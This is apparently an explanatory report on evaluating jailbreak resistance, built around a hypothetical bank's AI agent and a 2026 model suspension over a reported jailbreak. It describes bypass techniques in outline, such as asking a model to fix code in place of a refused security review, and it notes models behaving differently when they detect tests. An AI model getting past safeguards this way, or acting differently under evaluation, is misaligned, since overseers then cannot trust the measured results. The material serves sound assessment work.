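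Franco lists other limits. The judges saw only the answers that the first program had flagged, so they could not catch any successes it missed. Nobody has checked the judges' decisions by hand on a large scale. The tests also left out the filters, instructions and monitoring that a company might add to a finished product, and these would probably lower the rates. The bank should treat the figures as evidence about the model beneath its agent and test the agent separately.

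### Costlier to break, but still breakable

FAR.AI's leaderboard suggests that the best safeguards have become expensive to defeat. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either at an estimated cost of less than $14,000. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

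A model can give hundreds of harmful answers and still have no cheap universal jailbreak for the most dangerous subjects. Franco's work produced 620 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5, but it counted single answers on any harmful subject, and its search succeeded on only 0.6 per cent of cybersecurity requests to that model. FAR.AI looked for a reliable way to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

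The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools, and did not appear to make it less capable. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks before release, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

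FAR.AI may have found nothing because those fixes worked, or because UK AISI's testers had more skill, time or access. Either way, $14,000 is a lower limit on the cost of the attacks FAR.AI considered, and other attacks may be cheaper.

Safeguards appear to have improved. Attackers now need hours of expert work where a copied prompt used to be enough, and Anthropic's classifiers went from refusing 44 per cent of traffic to refusing almost none. Many jailbreaks also make the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent under one jailbreak and 32 per cent under another. UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay easy, widespread misuse, which gives society time to prepare.

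The evidence for caution is equally strong. UK AISI had broken every system it tested, and none of the studies here shows that a safeguard is unbreakable. An attack that takes months to develop can cost a few hundred dollars to run. Companies can run an open-weight model without its external filters, and Davies estimates that such models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

The view that matters more to the bank depends on whether it expects lone fraudsters or organised gangs, because a gang can spread the cost of a jailbreak over many victims.

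### How long a result lasts

A test result applies to a particular version of a product, facing the attacks that the testers knew about. Either can change within weeks.

A model update can weaken some protections and strengthen others. In Franco's tests, one persuasive rewording worked on 0.5 per cent of criminal and economic requests to Fable 5 and 15.7 per cent of those to Fable 5.1. This category includes fraud, so the bank could lose much of its protection if the developer moved the bank's agent from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. On child-safety requests, the success rate of search fell from 10.2 to 5.5 per cent after the update.

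Part of the difference may come from the attacker, because Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates for persuasion and search by similar amounts, but they rose very unevenly. That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because persuasion depends on a single well-written message and the newer model may write better ones. Repeating the Fable 5 tests with the newer attacker would settle this, but Franco has not done so.

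Changing a system's filter can affect its jailbreak resistance more than changing its model. Cunningham and colleagues compared safeguards on two different Claude models and judged that the difference in models hardly affected the comparison, because the robustness of such systems depends mainly on their filtering classifiers. An auditor who checks only the model's version number could miss a more important change to the filter.

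Test results also depend on the product's instructions and tools. Gupta and colleagues found that safety reminders in the instructions can greatly reduce forbidden tool calls, so deleting one to save space could make an earlier good result no longer hold. If the bank lets its agent make payments, earlier tests of its written answers don't show whether a jailbreak could move money. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their work, which tested a chatbot on preset questions.

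New attacks can make a test result obsolete even if the bank changes nothing. The CyberScoop podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that then worked directly on frontier systems. An attacker can therefore practise on a free model, where the bank's monitoring cannot detect the failed attempts.

Reports of failures can also go out of date. If the bank's developer blocks a published jailbreak, a report from the previous week may no longer describe the product. But retesting the same prompt shows only whether the developer blocked that prompt. Testers have to try variations to find out whether the weakness remains.

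Ulurmak and Kurban recommend repeatedly testing a panel of exact model versions, which would distinguish a change in the product from a change in the test. On a smaller scale, the bank could pay for new adaptive attacks before a major release or after somebody publishes a promising technique. Between those tests, rerunning its fixed set would catch a sudden loss of protection like the one in Fable 5.1, if the set included persuasive rewordings.

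### When a model recognises a test

Models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use. If a model refuses more often when a prompt looks like a test, the measured refusal rate will be too high. The rate could also be too low, if the model refuses less often when it seems that nobody will act on the answer.

UK AISI used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests for models that deliberately underperformed. It found no model reasoning about doing so, but in a few cases models noticed that they were being evaluated and behaved differently. The review did not measure how this affects jailbreak success rates, so it can't be used to adjust Franco's figures or anyone else's. Ulurmak and Kurban want claims about whether models recognize tests to state the conditions, the number of cases and the scoring method.

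The problem mainly concerns refusals by the model itself. A separate filter that only scores text has less opportunity to behave differently during tests, although a filter trained on well-known test prompts may also recognise them.

The bank's testers can reduce the risk by sending attacks through ordinary customer accounts, in the middle of plausible conversations about cards and payments. They could also send the same requests in the style of a public test set. Suppose the agent refused 98 per cent of requests in the test style and 85 per cent in realistic conversations. The model might have detected the test, or the realistic conversations might have disguised the requests better. Either way, the bank should use the 85 per cent figure to estimate how the agent will behave with customers.

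## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict an AI model for the first time. The model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had been available for three days, and the company took it offline for everyone. Officials, Anthropic and outside experts disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and most people who joined the argument had not seen the evidence.

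### From launch to return

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers that detect certain requests, such as those about hacking, and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacked the hacking safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use the model to find and repair flaws in important software.

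Within days somebody posted screenshots of alleged jailbreaks. Separately, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

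On June 12 the government telephoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A Commerce Department letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone that evening. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra classifier.

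| Evidence | Who produced it | What it could show | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty of over 1,000 hours | Outside researchers, in Anthropic's programme | Whether a universal jailbreak was easy to find | Anthropic |
| Screenshots of alleged jailbreaks | An independent jailbreaker | That some model gave those answers | Anthropic, from its stored traffic |
| Report on finding vulnerabilities | Amazon researchers | Whether one way of asking got past a refusal | Amazon, Anthropic, the government and one outside expert |
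| Comparison with weaker models | Anthropic | Whether the reported answers gave attackers anything new | Anyone with the Amazon report and access to the models |
| Block rate of over 99 per cent | Anthropic | Whether the extra classifier stops the reported technique | Anthropic and government testers |
| Favourable opinion of the safeguards | Government testers, as Anthropic reports it | Whether somebody outside the company found them strong | The government testers |

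### The tests before launch

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a success is compatible with a universal jailbreak taking about 330 hours to find on average.

Another outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful hacking requests as single messages, plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns and start again when the safeguards blocked it. The company cautioned that most of the tasks in that test were simple and unlike real attacks.

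The UK AI Security Institute's results were less reassuring. Anthropic's launch post says the institute "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds from the model card that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic maintained on June 12 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both accounts can be true if the institute's technique covered too few kinds of request to count as universal, but a customer who read only about the 1,000 hours would have overestimated the model's resistance to jailbreaks.

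None of these tests ruled out narrow jailbreaks, and Anthropic had warned at launch that preventing every jailbreak was probably impossible. The Amazon finding therefore did not contradict the company's published results.

### The disputed screenshots

The screenshots came from a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, they showed answers about subjects including hacking, chemistry and explosives, which Pliny obtained by using several AI agents together. Anthropic replied that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources.

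Outsiders could not tell from the images whether Fable 5 had produced the answers. This is particularly difficult with Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 takes over when a classifier detects a forbidden subject. Anthropic notifies the user when this happens, but a cropped screenshot might not include the notice, so an honest researcher could mistake an Opus answer for a Fable one. Anthropic has not given this as the explanation. The company keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days and could look for the original conversations, but everybody else had to trust its account of what it found. A complete recording, with the account and the time of each request, would have let an independent reviewer match the answers to the logs and confirm which model produced them.

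Anthropic's second point depends on its definition of a jailbreak. The company told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity. In its view, Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which leaves the separate classifiers in place. That describes the safeguards fairly, but Anthropic also counts the model's training to refuse among its defences, and its definition lets a company deny that a jailbreak happened whenever the answer is harmless. Anthropic could have been clearer by reporting that the refusals had failed, that the classifiers had held, and how useful the answers were.

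Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain dangerous content, though such a review can miss unfamiliar attacks.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon's report is not public. The best outside account is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the firm's head, Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked to read the report. She explains that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

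Moussouris does not consider this a bypass, because people who defend software need a model to find flaws, repair them and check the repairs. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, explains that officials might still worry because the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to locate flaws.

Known and planted flaws make sense for a first test because the researchers can check the model's answers against a list. Results on such flaws are much weaker evidence that the technique would help someone find serious unknown flaws, the ability that made Mythos alarming.

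Anthropic's description of the report changed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (June 12, 2026) mentioned a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris may have been describing the same code when she wrote about test scripts, because one way to test a repair is to try to trigger the flaw. An official who heard that the model wrote a test would probably have been much calmer than one who heard that it wrote an exploit, and few people had the report to check which description was fairer.

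By Anthropic's account, Fable 5's safeguards failed in a limited sense. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, a precaution it calls a "safety margin". It describes the Amazon technique as a borderline case that gave access to one behaviour inside this margin. An auditor should record the technique as a bypass with little apparent harm.

Moussouris knows the field well and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but Anthropic chose her, which limited her ability to persuade the other side. Kahn relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement might have made matters worse. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper, so their letter is better evidence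 of how much defenders value these models than of what Amazon found.

### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic's main argument was that other models could produce what Amazon had obtained from Fable 5. The company reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also tested eight models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, on the single exploit demonstration, and all eight could produce it.

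If these results are right, an attacker gained little or nothing from those particular answers. That is important evidence about harm, but it doesn't show whether anyone got past the safeguard, because a safeguard can fail even when the answers it lets through are harmless.

The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. For example, a technique might get Fable 5 to find 40 flaws. Any recent model could find 30 of them, but only a Mythos-class model could find the other ten. Researchers who tried the technique only on code with the easier flaws would see every weaker model match Fable 5, and might conclude that the technique was harmless.

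A better test would use difficult code whose flaws the models could not have seen in training. Testers would give it to Opus 4.8, to Fable 5 with the Amazon technique, and to Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards. If Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8, the technique would not be giving access to the stronger model's abilities. If Fable 5 came close to Mythos 5, the government's alarm would look justified. Anthropic states that the reported technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but its post does not describe a comparison like this. The post also omits how many attempts each model had and how many false alarms each raised, which matter because a list of 500 suspected flaws with only three real ones would not help an attacker much.

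### The government's reasons

Anthropic says the Commerce Department's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The public explanation comes mostly from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration. According to Sacks, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a partner trusted by both sides had jailbroken the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from Mythos's hacking abilities. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he declined. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition.

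This argument is reasonable if the bypass gave people those abilities, but the public accounts of Amazon's report do not show that it did.

An administration official also told Axios that the government had left other companies' models alone because they did not reach the level that Mythos had set. This partly answers Anthropic's complaint that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. It makes sense to demand stronger safeguards for a more dangerous model and to treat a flaw in them more seriously. But a weaker model's answers are still relevant because they help show whether the flaw let anything dangerous through.

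The government had some reason to trust Amazon as a source, because the company has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had a lot to lose by exaggerating, although it also develops its own AI models. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials, but not what evidence they offered. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, which fits Anthropic's claim that the problem was not limited to Fable 5. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

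The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had expanded the list of organisations with access to Mythos, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. Tom's Hardware relays a report that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when the two discussed the jailbreak.

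These concerns would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic already supplied without the hacking safeguards. They also mean even a perfect test of the Amazon technique might not have settled the dispute.

### Acting before the severity was clear

There is a good case for acting on incomplete evidence, because the government can lift a suspension when it learns more, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. On June 12, officials knew that Anthropic itself considered the underlying model too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. They also had a report of a technique so simple that others might stumble on it.

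Suppose a week's suspension would cost users $300 million, and a serious jailbreak would cause $15 billion of extra damage in the same week. Suspending the model would be worthwhile if the jailbreak had more than a 2 per cent chance of being serious, and nobody could have ruled that out in one afternoon.

The result depends on how much help Fable 5 gives attackers beyond what other models provide. If attackers can get the same help from Opus 4.8 or Kimi K2.7, withdrawing Fable 5 prevents very little damage and takes a useful tool from the people repairing software. Officials needed to know quickly whether other models gave the same answers, and this was probably one of the easier questions to investigate, since testers could give the same code to several models.

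The argument therefore supports a pause of a few days better than an 18-day one. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Press accounts at the time suggested that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. If so, the officials were asking for something no developer knows how to build, and evidence about this jailbreak could never have satisfied them. A stated end point, such as "until government testers have compared five models on the same code", would have made the suspension easier to defend.

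The letter's legal basis was also uncertain. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that Congress had not designed for models people use over the internet.

CNAS recommends a standing process run by the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, test it on models from different companies and then judge its severity. The government could still act within hours if it had to, but it would have staff ready to start testing the same day.

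### The extra classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report and says the classifier blocks the specific technique "in over 99% of cases". The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

Anthropic does not state how many cases it tried, who wrote them or how much they varied. If it repeated Amazon's prompts on different code, the figure shows that the classifier recognises those prompts. The figure would be much more impressive if independent testers had spent a week rewording them. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9 per cent, or one miss in 1,000 attempts, while Anthropic's wording allows almost ten. The difference matters most against somebody who can keep trying.

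Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable 5 can still find these vulnerabilities and that the classifier only intercepts requests to do so. It adds that a classifier tuned to one known technique does nothing about undiscovered ones. That is probably an overstatement, because a trained classifier may also catch similar requests, but the 99 per cent figure doesn't show how many of those it catches.

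When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the user might still get much the same answer. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the answers were never dangerous. The figure therefore measures how often the classifier keeps Fable 5 from answering, and may be weak evidence of what answer the user receives.

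Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that, since the fix, the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it did not publish the size of the increase. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and a programmer deciding whether to use the model would want the equivalent figure for July.

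According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published its methods and results, which would make this valuable independent evidence. Readers have only the company's summary of a favourable opinion, without an attempt budget or a success rate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which confirms the approval but gives no measurements either.

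The opinion also covers the safeguards in place when the government restricted the model. If CAISI judged those extraordinarily strong as well, the new classifier can hardly have turned an unsafe product into a safe one. Independent results from after the change, such as FAR.AI's in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, cannot show how strong the safeguards were in June.

### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

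Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners started work on a common way to rate jailbreaks in response to the dispute. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to find its level.

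| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon technique, from public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond their existing tools | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Several vulnerabilities; wider reach unknown |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the output into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI models | Simple wording, but several manual steps to make scripts |
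| Discoverability | The technique is public, or easy to come across | Probably high, since the request is so ordinary |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. The outcome of the Amazon case would therefore depend almost entirely on Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. The rule is sensible for judging harm, but it relies heavily on one test, and a developer that tests only easy examples could too readily give a jailbreak a zero.

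The score for capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw just before then would have been very serious. The same help today would score zero, because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall as other tools improve, even if nobody fixes the jailbreak.

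Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of Anthropic's other examples. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks would rate CJS-4, and a harmless database attack copied from common tutorials would rate CJS-0.

Adding the scores can understate the danger of a jailbreak that is narrow and hard to find. Anthropic therefore treats the calculated level as a minimum. Assessors can raise it if, for example, a narrow technique reveals a critical flaw in widely used software or no fix is likely soon.

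The draft is less helpful on who should do the scoring. A developer has an interest in a low score for its own product. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the largest developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he writes that, in FAR.AI's experience, developers listen to reports but contest their severity and decide by themselves when to update their safeguards. CNAS would have the government score jailbreaks, using four criteria that CNAS proposes. Three of them overlap with Anthropic's. The fourth, "depth", is whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic's criteria do not cover this directly, though it could matter a great deal for an attack with many steps.

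The scale would not help the bank with its fraud control because it covers hacking. Anthropic lists fraud and scams as outside the scope of Fable 5's hacking classifiers unless they involve malware or something similar. A jailbreak that produced a script for deceiving pensioners would have to be rated on a different scale, however effective the script was.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use for software flaws. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the system grades a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria closely resemble the first three in Anthropic's draft.

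## Who assesses, with what access, and how firmly they can conclude

By the end of an audit, the bank's auditor may have a misuse policy, a screenshot of the filter's settings, notes from a demonstration and a report on 2,000 attempts to jailbreak the agent. The auditor has to turn these into a conclusion that a customer or regulator can use. How firm that conclusion can be depends on the evidence, how much the bank let the auditor see, and who pays the auditor.

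### Starting from the claim

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that an auditor settle the claim, the boundary of the system, the threats and the pass mark before choosing tests, rather than start with whatever test is available and then look for a claim that the result supports. For example, a public set of English jailbreak prompts might suit a claim about the bank's Irish website but be useless for one about its Portuguese website.

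This advice comes from a study of what any method for auditing AI robustness should provide. Two researchers screened 2,890 publications, and the team derived 43 general requirements from the 74 publications it kept. It then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement, and 81 per cent of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". Two respondents pointed out that the list neglected components supplied by other companies, so the team added a 44th requirement. Auditors should identify the outside models and services a system depends on, and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. The bank licenses its model and buys its filter, so this applies to most of its safeguards.

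The survey is weaker support than the 81 per cent figure makes it appear. The team invited 1,720 people it had found on GitHub and LinkedIn, and 143 replied. Of the 128 whose answers it used, 40 per cent had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness and another 41 per cent had one to three years. Nobody has yet tested the requirements in a real audit. They are probably most useful as a checklist for finding omissions in a report, such as a missing list of excluded threats.

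### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors examining the same claim can differ greatly in how much they check. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of companies that develop the most advanced models.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions with filters on or off; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documents and practice; abilities that take skilled prompting to reveal; any deliberate concealment |
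| 2, moderate | Months; test logs, decision records and staff interviews; ability to remove every safeguard | Sloppy practice; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
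| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden systems | Evasion techniques that nobody anticipated |

First-level auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. Suppose the bank's policy requires staff to review serious alerts within four hours, but nobody has opened the alert queue since August. A first-level auditor could read the policy and spend three weeks attacking the agent without learning this. A second-level auditor would probably notice within a day, because they would look at the alert records and talk to the staff.

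Even the first level requires more than a review of documents, because the auditor must test the system. An auditor who had seen only the bank's policy, screenshot and demonstration would not reach it. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the peak of current practice and roughly estimate that it would cost a developer $300,000 to $600,000. A second-level audit might cost $1 million or more. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

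Second-level auditors also check that the model they tested is the one the company has deployed. Without this check, accurate test results can lead to wrong conclusions about the company, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, the bank's auditor might test the Irish website while readers assume the result covers the Portuguese one, or an engineer might relax the filter a week after the test.

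A higher level of assurance means more confidence in the conclusion, even if that conclusion is unfavourable. For example, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that the bank's agent is easy to jailbreak.

### How a safety case connects claims and evidence

An auditor with more access can collect more evidence, but someone still has to explain what each piece supports. Engineers in safety-critical industries do this in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers start the case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system.

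A safety case has a broad claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. A worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also includes "warrants", which state what a step in the argument depends on, and "defeaters", which record what could undo a claim. Defeaters are especially helpful in safety cases about jailbreak resistance because the company has to write down how its own argument might fail.

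*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model cannot cause the harm. In a control case, the developer argues that the model could, but that its safeguards keep the risk low. The model behind the bank's agent can write a persuasive phone script, so the bank needs a control case.

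*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a control case for an imaginary developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The top claim is that the model does not increase expected harm above a set threshold. The developer supports this by arguing that only one route to harm matters, that its safeguards and procedures keep the risk on that route low enough, and that it will maintain them.

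Most of the evidence comes from a red team, whose members try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how many requests each person gets answered over time. It leaves their accounts open because closing them would make the results erratic. Each time it would have closed an account, it adds to that person's recorded time the time a separate team needed to get around the identity checks and open another. The bank could include its own account closures in the test in the same way, instead of leaving them out.

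The developer then estimates whether the extra time would put attackers off. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of people who try each year and D is the damage from one success. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards increase the time an attacker needs to reach the same chance of success.

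Suppose 100 people try each year, each success causes $10 million of damage, and anyone who finishes the project has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. Without safeguards, the project takes 20 days. If 40 people would persist that long, the expected harm is $40 million a year. If the safeguards add 60 days and only five people would persist for all 80, the expected harm falls to $5 million a year. The developer subtracts the harm that people would cause without the model, say $2 million, and compares the remaining $3 million with its threshold.

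The red team keeps working after release because a new jailbreak could suddenly undo this. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer that needed a month to respond would be quick enough.

Much of the underlying evidence in this case is expert judgement, including on whether the requests are representative and the estimates cautious. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are highly uncertain. An auditor would want to know who the experts are and whether they work for the developer.

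The method also suits slow projects that require many requests. A fraudster needs only one script and could use it the same afternoon, so if the bank took a month to respond, it would be too late. Clymer and colleagues accept that this kind of case is hard to make for such threats.

### A safety case for the bank's agent

The bank can still use the structure. Its top claim is the one it agreed with the auditor for version 4 on the Irish website, that a member of the public who makes up to ten attempts at each disguised request succeeds with fewer than 5 per cent of them.

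| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | Auditor's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank has defined what counts as help with fraud | Misuse policy | Testers disagree about borderline answers | Supported |
| The safeguards are connected and handle plain requests | Demonstration; screenshot of the settings | The product manager showed a special build | Supported, if the auditor used an ordinary customer account |
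| The testers attacked the same agent that customers use | Matching hashes of the filter, its settings and the instructions | The developer changed the model without renaming it | Supported for the bank's own components |
| Fewer than 5 per cent of disguised requests succeed within ten attempts | Test report: 8 of 200 succeeded | A technique that works on most requests | Not supported |
| The bank will notice new jailbreaks and respond | Policy's four-hour deadline; alert records | The monitoring does not recognise the jailbreak | Unknown until the auditor sees the records |

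The top claim holds on the day of the test only if the first four claims are true. The fifth matters to anyone relying on the result later.

More evidence for one claim does not strengthen another, so ten more screenshots from the bank would not change the fourth row. The auditor also cannot be more confident in the top claim than in the least certain claim it depends on. If the auditor started by treating every failure rate as equally likely, 8 successful attacks in 200 would leave about a two-in-three chance that the true rate is below 5 per cent. That chance would be lower after allowing for the templates that many of the prompts shared.

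The adaptive test, in which one technique worked on 150 of the 200 requests, is worse for the bank. If somebody published the technique, a member of the public could use it on the first attempt, and the top claim would be false. This is so even if, as the bank could object, that person would not have found the technique in ten attempts.

The outside testers' results also conflict with the bank's policy, which forbids a release if more than 1 per cent of disguised requests succeed in the bank's own test. The testers succeeded in exactly 1 per cent of attempts, but with 4 per cent of requests. On a plain reading, the policy's limit applies to requests, so the 4 per cent figure is the relevant one and exceeds it. The auditor should ask what the bank's own test found before the bank released version 4, and how many attempts that test allowed.

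### Three versions of the conclusion

A timid auditor might write, "The bank has a misuse policy and has configured a filter to block requests for help with fraud." This is true but leaves out the only direct evidence about jailbreaks, which was unfavourable.

"Independent testing confirms that the bank's agent is protected against jailbreaks" would overstate the result. Customers would reasonably take this to cover both websites and every kind of attack, but the testers attacked only one website and found that the agent was not protected even there.

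For a better version, the auditor could follow a list in AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the company's July 2026 response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC recommends that a conclusion about a high-risk system identify the system and its approved limits, the evidence, the findings and limitations, the remaining risks, the person accountable and the changes that call for reassessment. For the bank, that might produce:

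> Between November 9 and 13, 2026, an outside firm paid by the bank attacked version 4 of the agent on the Irish website, using single messages in English. The firm tried each of 200 disguised requests up to ten times, and 8 of them produced a usable fraud script. This does not establish a failure rate below 5 per cent, because the true rate could be 8 per cent or higher. Over two days, two testers also found a technique that worked on 150 of the 200 requests. The agent resists most casual attempts but not a determined attacker. The firm did not examine the Portuguese website, attacks spread over several messages or the developer's training of the model. The head of fraud prevention decides whether the agent stays online while engineers repair the weakness. A change to the model, filter, instructions or tools requires a new assessment.

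The bank would probably prefer the overstated version, and it could hire a different auditor next year.

### AIUC's several roles

AIUC wrote AIUC-1, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Separate audit firms collect the other evidence and write the reports, but the company seeking a certificate chooses the firm. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the critic Zack Korman argues that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. The article compares it with credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them. That system contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

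AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC itself would bear the losses on agents it certifies. This is reasonable, since an assessor that only collects fees has less to lose from a bad certificate.

The incentive is strong only if the certified company buys the insurance, the policy covers the harm, and AIUC bears a substantial share of the loss instead of passing it to other insurers. Even then, the incentive is weaker for fraud. A pensioner who loses her savings to a caller will rarely learn that a bank's AI agent wrote the script, so a claim is unlikely.

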